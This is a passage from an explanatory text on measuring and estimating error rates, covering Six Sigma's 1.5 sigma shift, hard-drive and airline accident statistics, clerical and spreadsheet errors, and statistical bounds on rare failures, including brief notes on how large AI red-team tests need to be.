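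An analyst can also convert a defect rate to a sigma level, by finding the point on the normal curve that cuts off that share of the area and adding 1.5. For the insurance forms, with 15,000 DPMO, the point is 2.17 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a sigma level of 3.7. This figure only restates the DPMO, because nobody has measured a standard deviation for those forms, and none may exist.

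Some sources, including Wheeler when describing the claims of Six Sigma training courses, give 6.8 per million instead of 3.4. That figure comes from counting both tails beyond 4.5 standard deviations, but a mean that moves towards one limit moves away from the other. The rate therefore stays at 3.4 per million even if the mean spends half its time on each side of the target. The 6.8 figure would be right for a process that stays centred with limits 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.

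The opposite mistake is to ignore the far tail, which makes no practical difference at six sigma but causes errors at lower levels. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, checked more than a hundred books on quality and found that 19 of the 26 with a table of sigma levels had it wrong. At two sigma, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in the mean leaves one limit 0.5 standard deviations away and the other 3.5 away. The common tables count the roughly 308,537 defects per million beyond the near limit but omit the 233 beyond the far one.

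| Sigma level | DPMO if centred | DPMO with the 1.5 shift | DPMO in the common tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,311 | 697,672 | 691,462 |
| 2 | 45,500 | 308,770 | 308,537 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 66,811 | 66,807 |
| 4 | 63 | 6,210 | 6,210 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 233 | 233 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Weltman and Swink estimate that the tables miss less than 1% of the defects even at one sigma, but they acknowledge that a wrong curve or a wrong shift could cause larger errors. The second and third columns show that including the shift changes the rate at four sigma by a factor of about a hundred.

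### The dispute over the 1.5 shift

Six Sigma's supporters disagree about what the 1.5 represents. In Harry's recollection of Smith, it is a typical movement of the mean. Under a definition from the American Society for Quality's *Six Sigma Forum Magazine*, quoted in Quality Digest, it is a maximum, and any process in control will shift from its target by up to that much over time. Elsewhere on iSixSigma, Harry denies that it is a literal movement and complains that many engineers falsely believe it is.

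In this last account, the shift corrects for sampling error. An engineer who estimates the standard deviation from a limited number of parts may, by chance, get too low a figure. Harry uses the chi-square distribution, which describes how such estimates vary, to argue that under typical conditions the worst-case error is equivalent to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

If an engineer estimates the standard deviation from 30 parts and accepts a 0.5% risk of being wrong, the true value could be as much as 1.49 times the estimate. Three true standard deviations would then be nearly 4.5 estimated ones, 1.5 more than the engineer expected. With 100 parts and the same risk, the difference is only about 0.7, so the value of 1.5 depends on the choice of sample size and risk. Harry acknowledges this, but the published tables use 1.5 for everything, including defect counts for which nobody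 has estimated a standard deviation. A wider spread also affects the defect rate differently from a shifted mean. If the true standard deviation were 1.49 times the estimate, a limit six estimated standard deviations away would be only about four true ones away, and a centred process would produce about 54 defects per million instead of 3.4.

Another argument is based on the control chart. An inspector who measures four parts at a time plots their average, which has half the standard deviation of single parts. Control limits set at three standard deviations of the average are therefore 1.5 standard deviations of single parts from the centre. According to GIGAcalculator, a site of statistical calculators, Harry and Davis Bothe both argued from samples of four that a real shift in the mean would probably go undetected.

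That is true of one sample and a small shift. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, the next average has a 16% chance of falling outside the limits. If it moves by 1.5, the chance is 50%, so an inspector who takes a sample every hour will need two hours on average to notice, and the chance of missing the shift ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. A reader commented in Quality Digest that no process could sustain an undetected shift of 1.5 over a run of a million units. The 3.4 per million figure is therefore too pessimistic as a long-run rate for a plant that uses control charts properly, but nothing in the argument limits the shift to 1.5 in a plant that doesn't use them.

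The same comment gives what may be the most sensible origin for the number. According to it, Harry told engineers to simulate their designs with every critical component 1.5 standard deviations off in the worst direction, to check whether the design would still work. A forum post in *What is the conversion for PPM defects vs. Sigma Equivalents?* quotes a similar account of Motorola's document "Our Six Sigma Challenge", in which 3.4 per million was the worst rate customers would see after a surprise, not the normal rate. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit with Smith's request for a wider design margin, which only needed to be generous.

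Ramberg, in Quality Digest, also defends the shift on practical grounds. He grants that 1.5 may be a bit large, but finds it more ridiculous to assume that anyone can hold a mean exactly on target. The shift accounts for what operators, materials and operating conditions add to short-term variation. Pyzdek, in *The 1.5 Sigma Shift*, goes further and treats it as a correction for everything the normal model leaves out, such as shipping damage or the conditions in which customers use the product. In Pyzdek's example, customers become unhappy after 15 minutes on hold, and the average wait is 12 minutes with a standard deviation of one minute. The normal curve predicts that 0.135% of calls will exceed the limit, and the shift raises the prediction to 6.68%.

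Pyzdek also applies the correction in reverse, adding 1.5 to the sigma level calculated from customer returns. In one example, a company ships 400 units and customers return 10 as defective, which is 2.5% of units, or a sigma level of 3.46 after the addition. Without the 1.5 correction, a level of 3.46 would correspond to 0.03% defective. Many statisticians regard this as taking undeserved credit. Pyzdek replies that customers saw 2.5% defective, while the company's internal measurements would have shown roughly 0.03%. But the company in the example made no internal measurements. Factories may well underestimate their customers' problems, but the example doesn't show that they do so by a factor of about 90.

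In 2026, Wheeler rejected the shift as "completely without foundation in either theory or practice". In the run of 200 measurements whose average kept swinging, the subgroup averages ranged from 5 standard deviations below the overall average to 10 above it. Wheeler has seen shifts of 8 or 9 standard deviations at other clients' plants, and in one case 30. Wheeler argues that no fixed allowance can make up for the unplanned changes in an unstable process.

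The best evidence on how far process means move comes from Stevenson's 2009 dissertation, *Detecting the process' 1.5 sigma shift*. Stevenson found that no process studies had been cited to justify the value of 1.5, and analysed 124 sets of data from one manufacturer that cast and machined parts and assembled them into vehicles. For each set, Stevenson split the series into stretches with a steady mean, found the stretch furthest from the overall average, and divided that distance by the standard deviation within the stretches. The median result was 1.34 standard deviations. The result was below 1.5 in 78 sets, between 1.51 and 2.25 in 28, and greater in 18.

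So Smith's guess was close to the middle of the range at this firm, but 37% of the processes shifted further. The median shift also varied with the kind of process, from 1.11 for the 57 studies of turning (cutting a part as it rotates) to 3.35 for the four of warranty claims. Stevenson chose the processes deliberately, not at random, and warns against generalising from them. Because Wheeler is a consultant, his examples probably lean towards troubled processes, so the two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary processes often shift by no more than about two standard deviations, though badly disturbed ones can shift by almost any amount.

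The next table shows the defect rates these shifts in the mean would produce in a process whose limits are six standard deviations from the target. Each rate assumes a normal distribution and applies only while the mean is at the position given.

| Distance of the mean from target, in standard deviations | Defects per million parts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 1.34 (Stevenson's median) | 1.6 |
| 1.5 (the convention) | 3.4 |
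| 2.25 | 88 |
| 3.29 (average of Stevenson's 18 largest) | 3,300 |
| 5 (Wheeler's swinging process, low point) | 159,000 |
| 10 (the same process, high point) | over 999,900 |

The defect rate is extremely sensitive to how far the process mean shifts, which varies from one process to the next, so readers can take an actual defect rate from the third row only if they know that the mean shifts by 1.5 standard deviations.

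The Six Sigma table is also based on the assumption that the error in setting up a process shrinks along with its spread, which may not happen. The shaft machine from the homework problem has limits three standard deviations from the target and a mean 1.6 standard deviations off, so it is almost a textbook case of a three-sigma process with the shift, and it spoils 80,800 shafts per million. Suppose the owner buys a machine with half the spread, which would count as six sigma, but whoever sets it up makes the same error of 0.0008 inches. That error is now 3.2 standard deviations, so the upper limit is only 2.8 from the mean, and about 2,600 shafts per million are too thick. To get near 3.4, the owner would have to cut the setting error as well.

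### Counting opportunities in software

Software, like AI answers, has no fields or diameters to count as opportunities. The obvious substitute is the line of code. If users find 50 defects in a 10,000-line program after release, and each line is an opportunity, the program has 5,000 DPMO, or a sigma level of 4.1. If programmers rewrite it in a wordier language that needs 20,000 lines, and users again find 50 defects, the DPMO halves and the sigma level rises to 4.3, although the users are no better off. Counting lines also leaves out opportunities for defects that consist of missing code, such as a check that nobody wrote.

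Function points avoid the first problem because they measure a program's size by what it does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces, rather than by the length of its code. But it is hard to decide how many opportunities for defects a function point contains.

The iSixSigma article that explains the Poisson formula tries to settle this with data from the software researcher Capers Jones. The data give the released defects per function point for teams at five levels of the Capability Maturity Model, which rates how disciplined an organisation's software development is. The worst teams released about 4.5 defects per function point. Since a function point must have room for at least that many, the article rounds up to 5 opportunities per function point. On this basis, average sigma levels run from about 2.5, at about 0.8 released defects per function point,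 to about 3.5, at 0.1. If the imaginary program has 100 function points, it has 500 opportunities and 100,000 DPMO, and its sigma level is 2.8, compared with 4.1 when lines of code are counted as opportunities.

The number 5 comes from the worst performance in one set of data. If Jones had found a team with 9 defects per function point, the same reasoning would have given about 10 opportunities, and the average levels would have risen from 2.5–3.5 to 2.9–3.8 even though no one's code had changed. The article says its sample is too limited to establish a general rule and invites readers to test the figure against other data. A buyer can compare two software teams without settling the number of opportunities, by using the figure Jones collected, defects per function point.

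## Error rates that machines, software and people actually reach

Six Sigma's 3.4 defects per million is a target, and the 64 per million that goes with a Cp of 1.33 is a prediction from a normal curve. A measured rate is the number of failures found divided by the number of chances to fail. For example, by late 1926 inspectors were finding 0.8% of Shewhart's telephone parts defective, or 8,000 per million. Measured rates for flights and for office work differ by a factor of tens of thousands, partly because of what people choose to count.

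### Hard drives

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure rates for its hard drives for more than thirteen years. Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, counts 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026. Because drives join and leave the fleet continually, the company divides failures by drive-days, where one drive-day is one drive running for one day. The fleet ran for 31.55 million drive-days, or about 86,400 drive-years, so the failure rate was 1.73% per drive per year. That is higher than in 2025, when the rate was 1.36% for the whole year, according to Backblaze (2026), and 1.13% in the last quarter.

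Failure rates for individual drive models ranged from 0 to 9.33% a year. Some of that spread is chance. One of the three models with no failures had only 239 drives, and at the fleet's average rate it would have had about one failure in the quarter. But chance can't explain the difference between a 12-terabyte HGST model, with 180 failures among 9,694 drives (7.63% a year), and a 22-terabyte WDC model, with 63 among 45,665 (0.55%). The HGST model accounted for 12% of the fleet's failures but under 3% of its drive-days. Its drives averaged seven years old and the WDC drives about a year and a half, which probably explains much of the difference. Age doesn't explain all of the variation between models, though, because a Seagate model averaging one year old failed at 3.3% a year and a Toshiba model averaging more than five years old failed at 1.94%.

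Under-reporting should be small here, since one company owns the drives and has to replace those that stop working. Someone still has to decide when a faulty drive counts as failed, a question Backblaze discussed in its report for the third quarter of 2025. Other hardware can fail less noticeably, and engineers at Google and Meta have reported processors that occasionally compute a wrong result without raising any alarm. Those errors don't appear in a log of breakdowns, so engineers have to look for them, for example by running calculations whose answers they already know.

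### Airliners

Three organisations publish a worldwide accident rate for 2025, and the highest is twice the lowest. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 in 33.1 million departures, or 1.09 per million. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counts 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures.

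Much of the difference comes from definitions. IATA counts an accident without deaths only if the aircraft has major structural damage and repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of its insured hull value, whichever is lower. Boeing also counts serious injuries, and in five of its 36 accidents, one person was seriously injured and the aircraft was undamaged. But Boeing leaves out injuries from turbulence, which the ICAO definition includes. It also leaves out propeller aircraft, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights in IATA's data, compared with 1.03 for jets. IATA also counts 36 jet accidents, but its list is different.

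The clearest difference is Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board. IATA includes the crash, but Boeing does not because its official classification was still "unknown or undetermined" when the company published its summary. Adding it would raise Boeing's accident rate only from 1.09 to 1.12 per million departures, but it would raise deaths on board from 67 to 308.

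Missing reports probably matter less than definitions. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the investigation reports they owed for accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Serious damage to an airliner is hard to hide, however, so a missing report mostly leaves the cause unknown. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts a growing number of such cases in the category "other end state". Accidents near the damage threshold, such as a tail scraping the runway, are the most likely to go uncounted. If IATA had missed one accident in five, the true rate would be about 1.65 per million flights, still well below ICAO's figure.

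IATA has not raised its $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has gradually brought milder accidents into the count. The fall in its accident rate from 1.61 per million flights in 2016 to 1.32 in 2025 therefore somewhat understates the improvement.

### Copying data

The best evidence on routine clerical work comes from medical research, where staff copy large amounts of data and other people check it. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data independently and a third settled any disagreements, 0.14% were wrong. Software that read scanned forms got 0.74% of fields wrong. When people had to find the values in a patient's medical record, they got 6.57% wrong.

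The last task, reading a medical record, requires finding the right entry among many and deciding what it means, while a typist copies what is in a box. The error rate for reading records was more than twenty times the typist's.

Newer studies of typing give rates that are similar or lower. In *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, staff at a fertility laboratory made 7 errors in 13,478 entries on paper (0.05%) and 1 in 18,752 on a computer (0.005%). These figures exclude a learning period, when the computer group did no better than the paper group.

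The usual way to measure typing errors is to have someone type the data again. In *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, a diabetes study, the coordinating centre retyped 5% of the forms every quarter and compared the results with the originals, which gave an error rate of 0.1% of fields. Retyping catches most typing slips, but it misses any mistake that both typists make, such as misreading the same bad handwriting, and it cannot detect a form that was wrong before anyone typed it. The 0.1% is therefore a fair estimate of typing errors but much too low as an error rate for the finished database. If the people who filled in the forms had taken the values from medical records, Garza and colleagues' 6.57% would be a better estimate of the total error rate.

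Garza and colleagues warn that differences in how people count errors and fields can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. If a form has 100 fields, half of them blank, and one error, the rate is 1% when an inspector counts every field and 2% when the inspector skips the blanks.

Error rates can also differ greatly within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* compares four sites that typed everything twice. The two versions disagreed on 0.015% of values at Gambissara and 2.12% at Dioro, about 140 times the rate. The errors at Dioro were concentrated in some patients' records. Each patient had about 690 values, so if the errors had been scattered at random, each patient would have had about fifteen and hardly any would have had none, but 56% had none. This suggests problems with particular forms or batches rather than general carelessness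 by the typists.

In a survey of tobacco use in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, 0.7% of the fields in the records for individuals contained a data entry error, and 24% of those records contained at least one, according to *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*. Either figure could appear in a summary as "the data entry error rate".

### Spreadsheets and code

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets from written problems. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong, or about one in 26.

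That figure depends partly on the problems. In one experiment, participants had to work out the cost of building two walls. The instructions mentioned in passing that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either wall, and many people forgot to include one of those numbers. More than half of the errors in the experiment were omissions, which Panko attributes to the wording.

Professional auditors and other inspectors also examined 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using, typically spending several days on each, and found errors in 94% of them. This figure is the share of spreadsheets with errors, while the 3.9% is the share of cells. If 3.9% of cells are wrong and a result depends on a chain of 25 of them, the chance of at least one error in the chain is about 63%. With 100 cells it is 98%. Even at a rate of 1% per cell, a chain of 100 would contain an error 63% of the time.

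The 94% may be too high for spreadsheets in general, because people are more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet that worries them. A simple average over a dozen studies gave 46%. These rates also depend on how thoroughly the auditors looked, since an inspector with two hours will miss errors that one with several days would find. Powell (2008) describes one early audit of 20 spreadsheets in which one person spent an average of two hours on each, and notes that its report gave no details of the method.

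Inspectors miss many errors even when they are looking for them. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, people found 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet on average. That figure gives a rough estimate of how much the audits understate the error rate per cell. Three of the audited spreadsheets have published cell error rates, of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%. If their inspectors caught only 60% of the errors, the true rates were 2.0%, 3.7% and 4.2%, close to the laboratory average. The real correction is probably smaller, because a team of three examined the first spreadsheet and someone rebuilt the other two in a separate modelling language. Both methods should catch more errors than one person reading through the cells.

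Programmers make errors at about the same rate. Panko cites four large collections of code inspections, published between 1986 and 2006, in which teams of readers found faults in 19 to 37 of every thousand lines. These figures are also too low because teams miss some faults, though fewer than a single reader, who finds only 20% to 40% of them. If the teams found 70%, the true range would be 27 to 53 per thousand lines.

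Readers found these faults during development, and the companies presumably fixed most of them before release. The closest figures for the faults left for users are Capers Jones's averages of 0.1 to 0.8 released defects per function point. Comparing those averages with a rate per line requires knowing how many lines each function point took.

### The measured rates together

The table puts the rates in one place.

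| What people counted | Measured rate | Rate per million | Period | How people found the failures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective telephone parts | 0.8% of units | 8,000 per million units | Late 1926 | Factory inspection | Shewhart |
| Hard drive failures | 1.73% of drives per year | 2.0 per million drive-hours | April–June 2026 | The owner's monitoring of its own fleet | Doyle |
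| Jet accidents | 36 in 33.1 million departures | 1.09 per million departures | 2025 | Government reports, airlines, manufacturers, press | Boeing |
| Accidents, jets and turboprops | 51 in 38.7 million flights | 1.32 per million flights | 2025 | Accident records, with a damage threshold | IATA |
| Accidents on scheduled airline flights | 85 in about 38 million flights | 2.2 per million departures | 2025 | Accident records, under ICAO's own definition | ICAO |
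| Faulty lines of code during development | 1.9% to 3.7% of lines | 19,000 to 37,000 per million lines | Studies from 1986–2006 | Teams reading the code | Panko |
| Wrong spreadsheet cells | 3.9% of cells | 39,000 per million cells | 14 laboratory studies, collected by 2016 | Researchers marking set problems | Panko |
| Spreadsheets with at least one error | 94% of spreadsheets | 940,000 per million spreadsheets | Mostly 1995–2001 | Inspections lasting several days | Panko |
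| Typing errors, one typist | 0.29% of fields | 2,900 per million fields | Studies from 1978–2008 | Comparison with a reference, by various methods | Garza and colleagues |
| Typing errors, two typists | 0.14% of fields | 1,400 per million fields | Studies from 1978–2008 | Comparison with a reference, by various methods | Garza and colleagues |
| Errors in values taken from medical records | 6.57% of fields | 65,700 per million fields | Studies from 1978–2008 | Comparison with a reference, by various methods | Garza and colleagues |

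People make far more errors when they interpret something or work it out than when they copy it. Error rates are about 2% to 7% per item for medical records, spreadsheet cells and lines of code, and a few tenths of a percent or less for typing.

Airline accidents are much rarer than any of the human errors in the table, but the two rates count different things, so they can't be used to compare the accuracy of pilots and accountants. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude has made an error, but it becomes an accident only if the other pilot, the air traffic controller and the warning systems all fail to catch it and the flight ends in death, serious injury or heavy damage. The spreadsheet studies count every wrong cell, including those that someone might have corrected later. A fairer comparison would set the accident rate against the rate at which spreadsheet errors cost companies large sums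 of money, which none of these studies measured.

The averages also hide large differences. IATA's accident rate for 2025 was 0.16 per million flights for airlines in North Asia and 7.86 for those in Africa. As with the wooden handles, a forecast for one airline or one drive model needs a narrower reference class than any row in the table, but a very narrow class contains few cases. IATA's rate of 64.86 per million flights for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, is based on four accidents in about 62,000 flights, and the rate the year before was zero.

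### Once in a hundred to once in a thousand

A common rule of thumb is that skilled people get a simple action wrong once in every 100 to 1,000 tries. Typing error rates mostly fit this range. When one typist enters the data, about one field in 345 is wrong, according to Garza and colleagues' review. The diabetes study's staff got about one in 1,000 wrong.

The range fits less well outside that kind of work. Safety engineers use the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake. It assigns each type of task a nominal error probability, which analysts raise for conditions such as unfamiliarity.

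| Type of task in HEART | Nominal probability of error per task | One in |
|---|---|---|
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 6 |
| Fairly routine task, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 11 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 | 50 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 333 |
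| Completely familiar, well-designed task, done several times an hour | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| Responding to a system's command with an automated supervisor | 0.00002 | 50,000 |

Only one of these six values lies between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. All six are starting points for an estimate, not measurements, so they don't belong in the table of measured rates. But a later review of about 35,000 papers found 175 usable sources of data, most of which were consistent with HEART's values.

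According to HEART, people make more errors than the rule of thumb predicts when they do a routine job in a hurry, and fewer when they do a familiar job with well-designed equipment. The fertility laboratory's staff, who made one error in about 1,900 paper entries, are an example of people doing a familiar job with well-designed equipment. The rule greatly underestimates errors in tasks that require thought, where even careful people make one error in every 15 to 50 items.

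Skill reduces spreadsheet errors less than one might expect. In the experiments in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, MBA students with little or no spreadsheet experience 2.1%, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience 1.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a real halving of the error rate. Panko reports that other research often finds novices make about twice as many errors as experienced people. Even halving the 3.9% average would leave about one cell in 50 wrong.

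Stress can matter more than experience. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is an older method that Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Panko reproduces its multipliers from the 1983 edition. Moderately high stress doubles the normal error rate of an experienced person following a procedure step by step. If the task requires diagnosis and decisions, the same stress multiplies the rate by five, or by ten for a novice. An error rate of one in 1,000 would then become one in 200 for the experienced person and one in 100 for the novice, which covers the whole range of the rule of thumb. Very low stress also doubles the rate, because boredom causes mistakes.

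The rule also doesn't define a "simple action". If a typical field takes five keystrokes, an error rate of one in 345 fields is roughly one in 1,700 keystrokes, so whether a typist's performance falls within the range depends on whether the action is filling in a field or pressing a key.

### Per flight and per hour

Hard drives had 2.0 failures per million drive-hours, and Boeing's jets had 1.09 accidents per million departures. These rates can't be compared directly because one is per hour and the other is per flight.

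According to Boeing, the fleet made 33.1 million departures and flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, an average of 2.37 hours per flight. Its 36 accidents amount to 1.09 per million departures, or 0.46 per million flight-hours. Per hour, the drives failed more than four times as often as the jets had accidents.

The gap is even wider per year. Boeing counts 30,660 jets in service, so 36 accidents are 0.12% per jet per year, compared with 1.73% per drive, a factor of about 15. It is wider than the hourly gap because a drive runs all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average jet in Boeing's count (which includes some in storage) flew only about 2,550. The yearly comparison is useful for budgeting replacements, and the hourly one for judging how well each machine stands up to use.

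Hours flown are a poor measure of a passenger's exposure to risk, because the risk is concentrated around takeoff and landing. Of the 31 fatal jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2016 to 2025, 22 happened during takeoff, initial climb, final approach or landing, which together take up about 6% of a 90-minute flight. Three happened during cruise, which takes up 57%.

This also limits the use of rates per flight-hour, including those that regulators set for aircraft systems, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Multiplying 0.46 accidents per million hours by ten hours gives 4.6 per million for a long-haul flight, which is almost certainly too high, since a ten-hour flight has one takeoff and one landing like any other. Rates per flight-hour can also mislead when comparing airlines. If one airline flew one-hour hops and another flew ten-hour routes, and each had 1.09 accidents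 per million flights, the long-haul airline would have a tenth of the accidents per flight-hour, although passengers would face the same risk on each flight.

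## Estimating and forecasting a low error rate from limited trials

Boeing could calculate a rate of about one accident per million departures because the world's jets made 33 million departures in a year. Someone testing a new tool has far fewer trials and may see no failures. Even if the tool gets through 300 trials without a failure, a tool that fails once in 200 trials on average would do the same about a fifth of the time. The 300 results can show only that the true failure rate is probably below some limit.

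### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of failure per trial, and assume the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances in the next. All *n* trials then succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 trials this is 22% if *p* is 0.5%, 4.9% if *p* is 1%, and 0.2% if *p* is 2%. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

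upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

If n trials produce no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n, so 300 error-free trials give a bound of 1% per trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons with more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has seen no complications of a given kind in 100 operations can rule out only rates above about 3% per operation.

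Showing that a rate is below Six Sigma's 3.4 per million takes about 881,000 trials with no failures. Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% per trial | Below 100 per million trials | Below 3.4 per million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30,000 | 881,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 47,400 | 1.40 million |
| 2 | 628 | 63,000 | 1.85 million |
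| 3 | 773 | 77,500 | 2.28 million |

A tool's true error rate has to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 881,000 trials without a failure. At 1.7 errors per million, half the target, it would pass only 22% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of the tool's real work. Asking a language model the same question 300 times reveals little about its error rate on other questions.

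Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one well-known test, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57% per prompt. Kaur calculates that this result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a clean result from a test of this size is almost no evidence of whether a developer has halved the rate of a rare failure.

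### Why Wheeler asks for 48,000 measurements

By the rule of three, 30,000 clean trials support a claim of 100 failures per million. Wheeler's figure of 48,000 is higher because Wheeler uses a different formula, the Agresti-Coull interval. As Wheeler (2021) explains in a comment under *So What Is the Fraction Nonconforming?*, the method adds two failures and two successes to the data before doing anything else. With *Y* failures in *n* trials, it gives:

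*q* = (*Y* + 2) / (*n* + 4)

interval = *q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*n* + 4))

With no failures in a large number of trials *n*, the centre of the interval is about 2/*n* and its upper end is about 4.8/*n*. The upper end therefore falls to 100 per million after about 48,000 trials without a failure.

Part of the gap arises because Wheeler's interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. An exact calculation with 2.5% at the top gives 3.7/*n*. The rest of the gap comes from the Agresti-Coull approximation, which sets the upper limit too high when there are no failures. If the true rate were 4.8/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 1% of the time, so Wheeler's limit is more conservative than its 95% label suggests. Both formulas are defensible, and the choice between them matters far less than the number of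 trials.

A tester can learn more from a small sample by measuring something finer than pass or fail, as engineers do when they measure a shaft's diameter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so even a request it normally refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer. The paper calculated that probability for each request in a small sample, fitted a straight line to transformed values of the ten highest, and extended the line to a larger number of requests. When it forecast misuse risk for 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

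The method has the weakness Wheeler found in fitted curves, because it relies on the shape of a tail beyond the data. But Jones and colleagues could check their line against the larger set of requests, while Wheeler's engineer, with 250 measurements, had no way to check his curve. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is an observed rate of zero.

### One failure per billion hours

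The regulators' target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is reasonable for an aircraft system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy.

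Running many copies at once shortens the test, but it can still take decades or longer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they say cost rarely allows more than ten. Even if every jet in the world carried the same system, reaching three billion flight hours would take 38 years at the 78.3 million hours that Boeing's fleet flew in 2025.

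Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the program must already have run for a billion without a failure. The rule of three gives a figure three times as large because it requires 95% confidence instead of even odds.

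Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one, but they would still need long tests to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If the programmers had made some of the same mistakes, two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, which is more than 300 times as often. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case, so the engineers could not tell which system they had.

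These figures apply to systems that run continuously. An emergency shutdown system has to work only when something calls on it, so testers count demands rather than hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure with a one-in-a-billion probability per ten-hour mission in about 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls take about ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

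Faster computers have since made long simulated tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 article published 20 years after their original argument, but say that the doubt shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

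So engineers also rely on other evidence, including the record of earlier products, mathematical proofs, simple designs, and small changes to designs that already work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that all of these help, but not enough to justify a claim of one failure per billion hours. If a company's development method has met its target on all ten previous projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it will succeed again is 11/12. The remaining 1/12 chance of missing the target is far too high to support such a claim. A proof shows that a program matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world.

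The aviation standard of the time prescribed good working methods for software instead of setting a numerical failure rate. *Design for Validation* reports that a British regulator who had helped to certify the Airbus A320 admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. British nuclear guidelines similarly told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety equipment must then supply the rest of the protection, which works as long as the software and the equipment don't fail for the same reason.

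### Starting from a base rate

In a comment on Wheeler's 2021 article, a reader from the pharmaceutical industry described a company that makes 30 batches of a drug over several months or years, all within specification. The Agresti-Coull upper limit on the defect rate is 13.8% of batches, and the reader asked how a boss would react to hearing that the rate could be so high. Another reader replied that nobody claims the rate is 13.8%, only that 30 batches can't rule it out. Both had a point, since the interval correctly describes what the 30 results show, but the company presumably has other knowledge about drug manufacturing.

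A base rate is one way to include that knowledge. The forecaster treats the reference class as if it were a number of earlier trials, *w*, and adds the new results:

forecast = (*w* × base rate + failures) / (*w* + trials)

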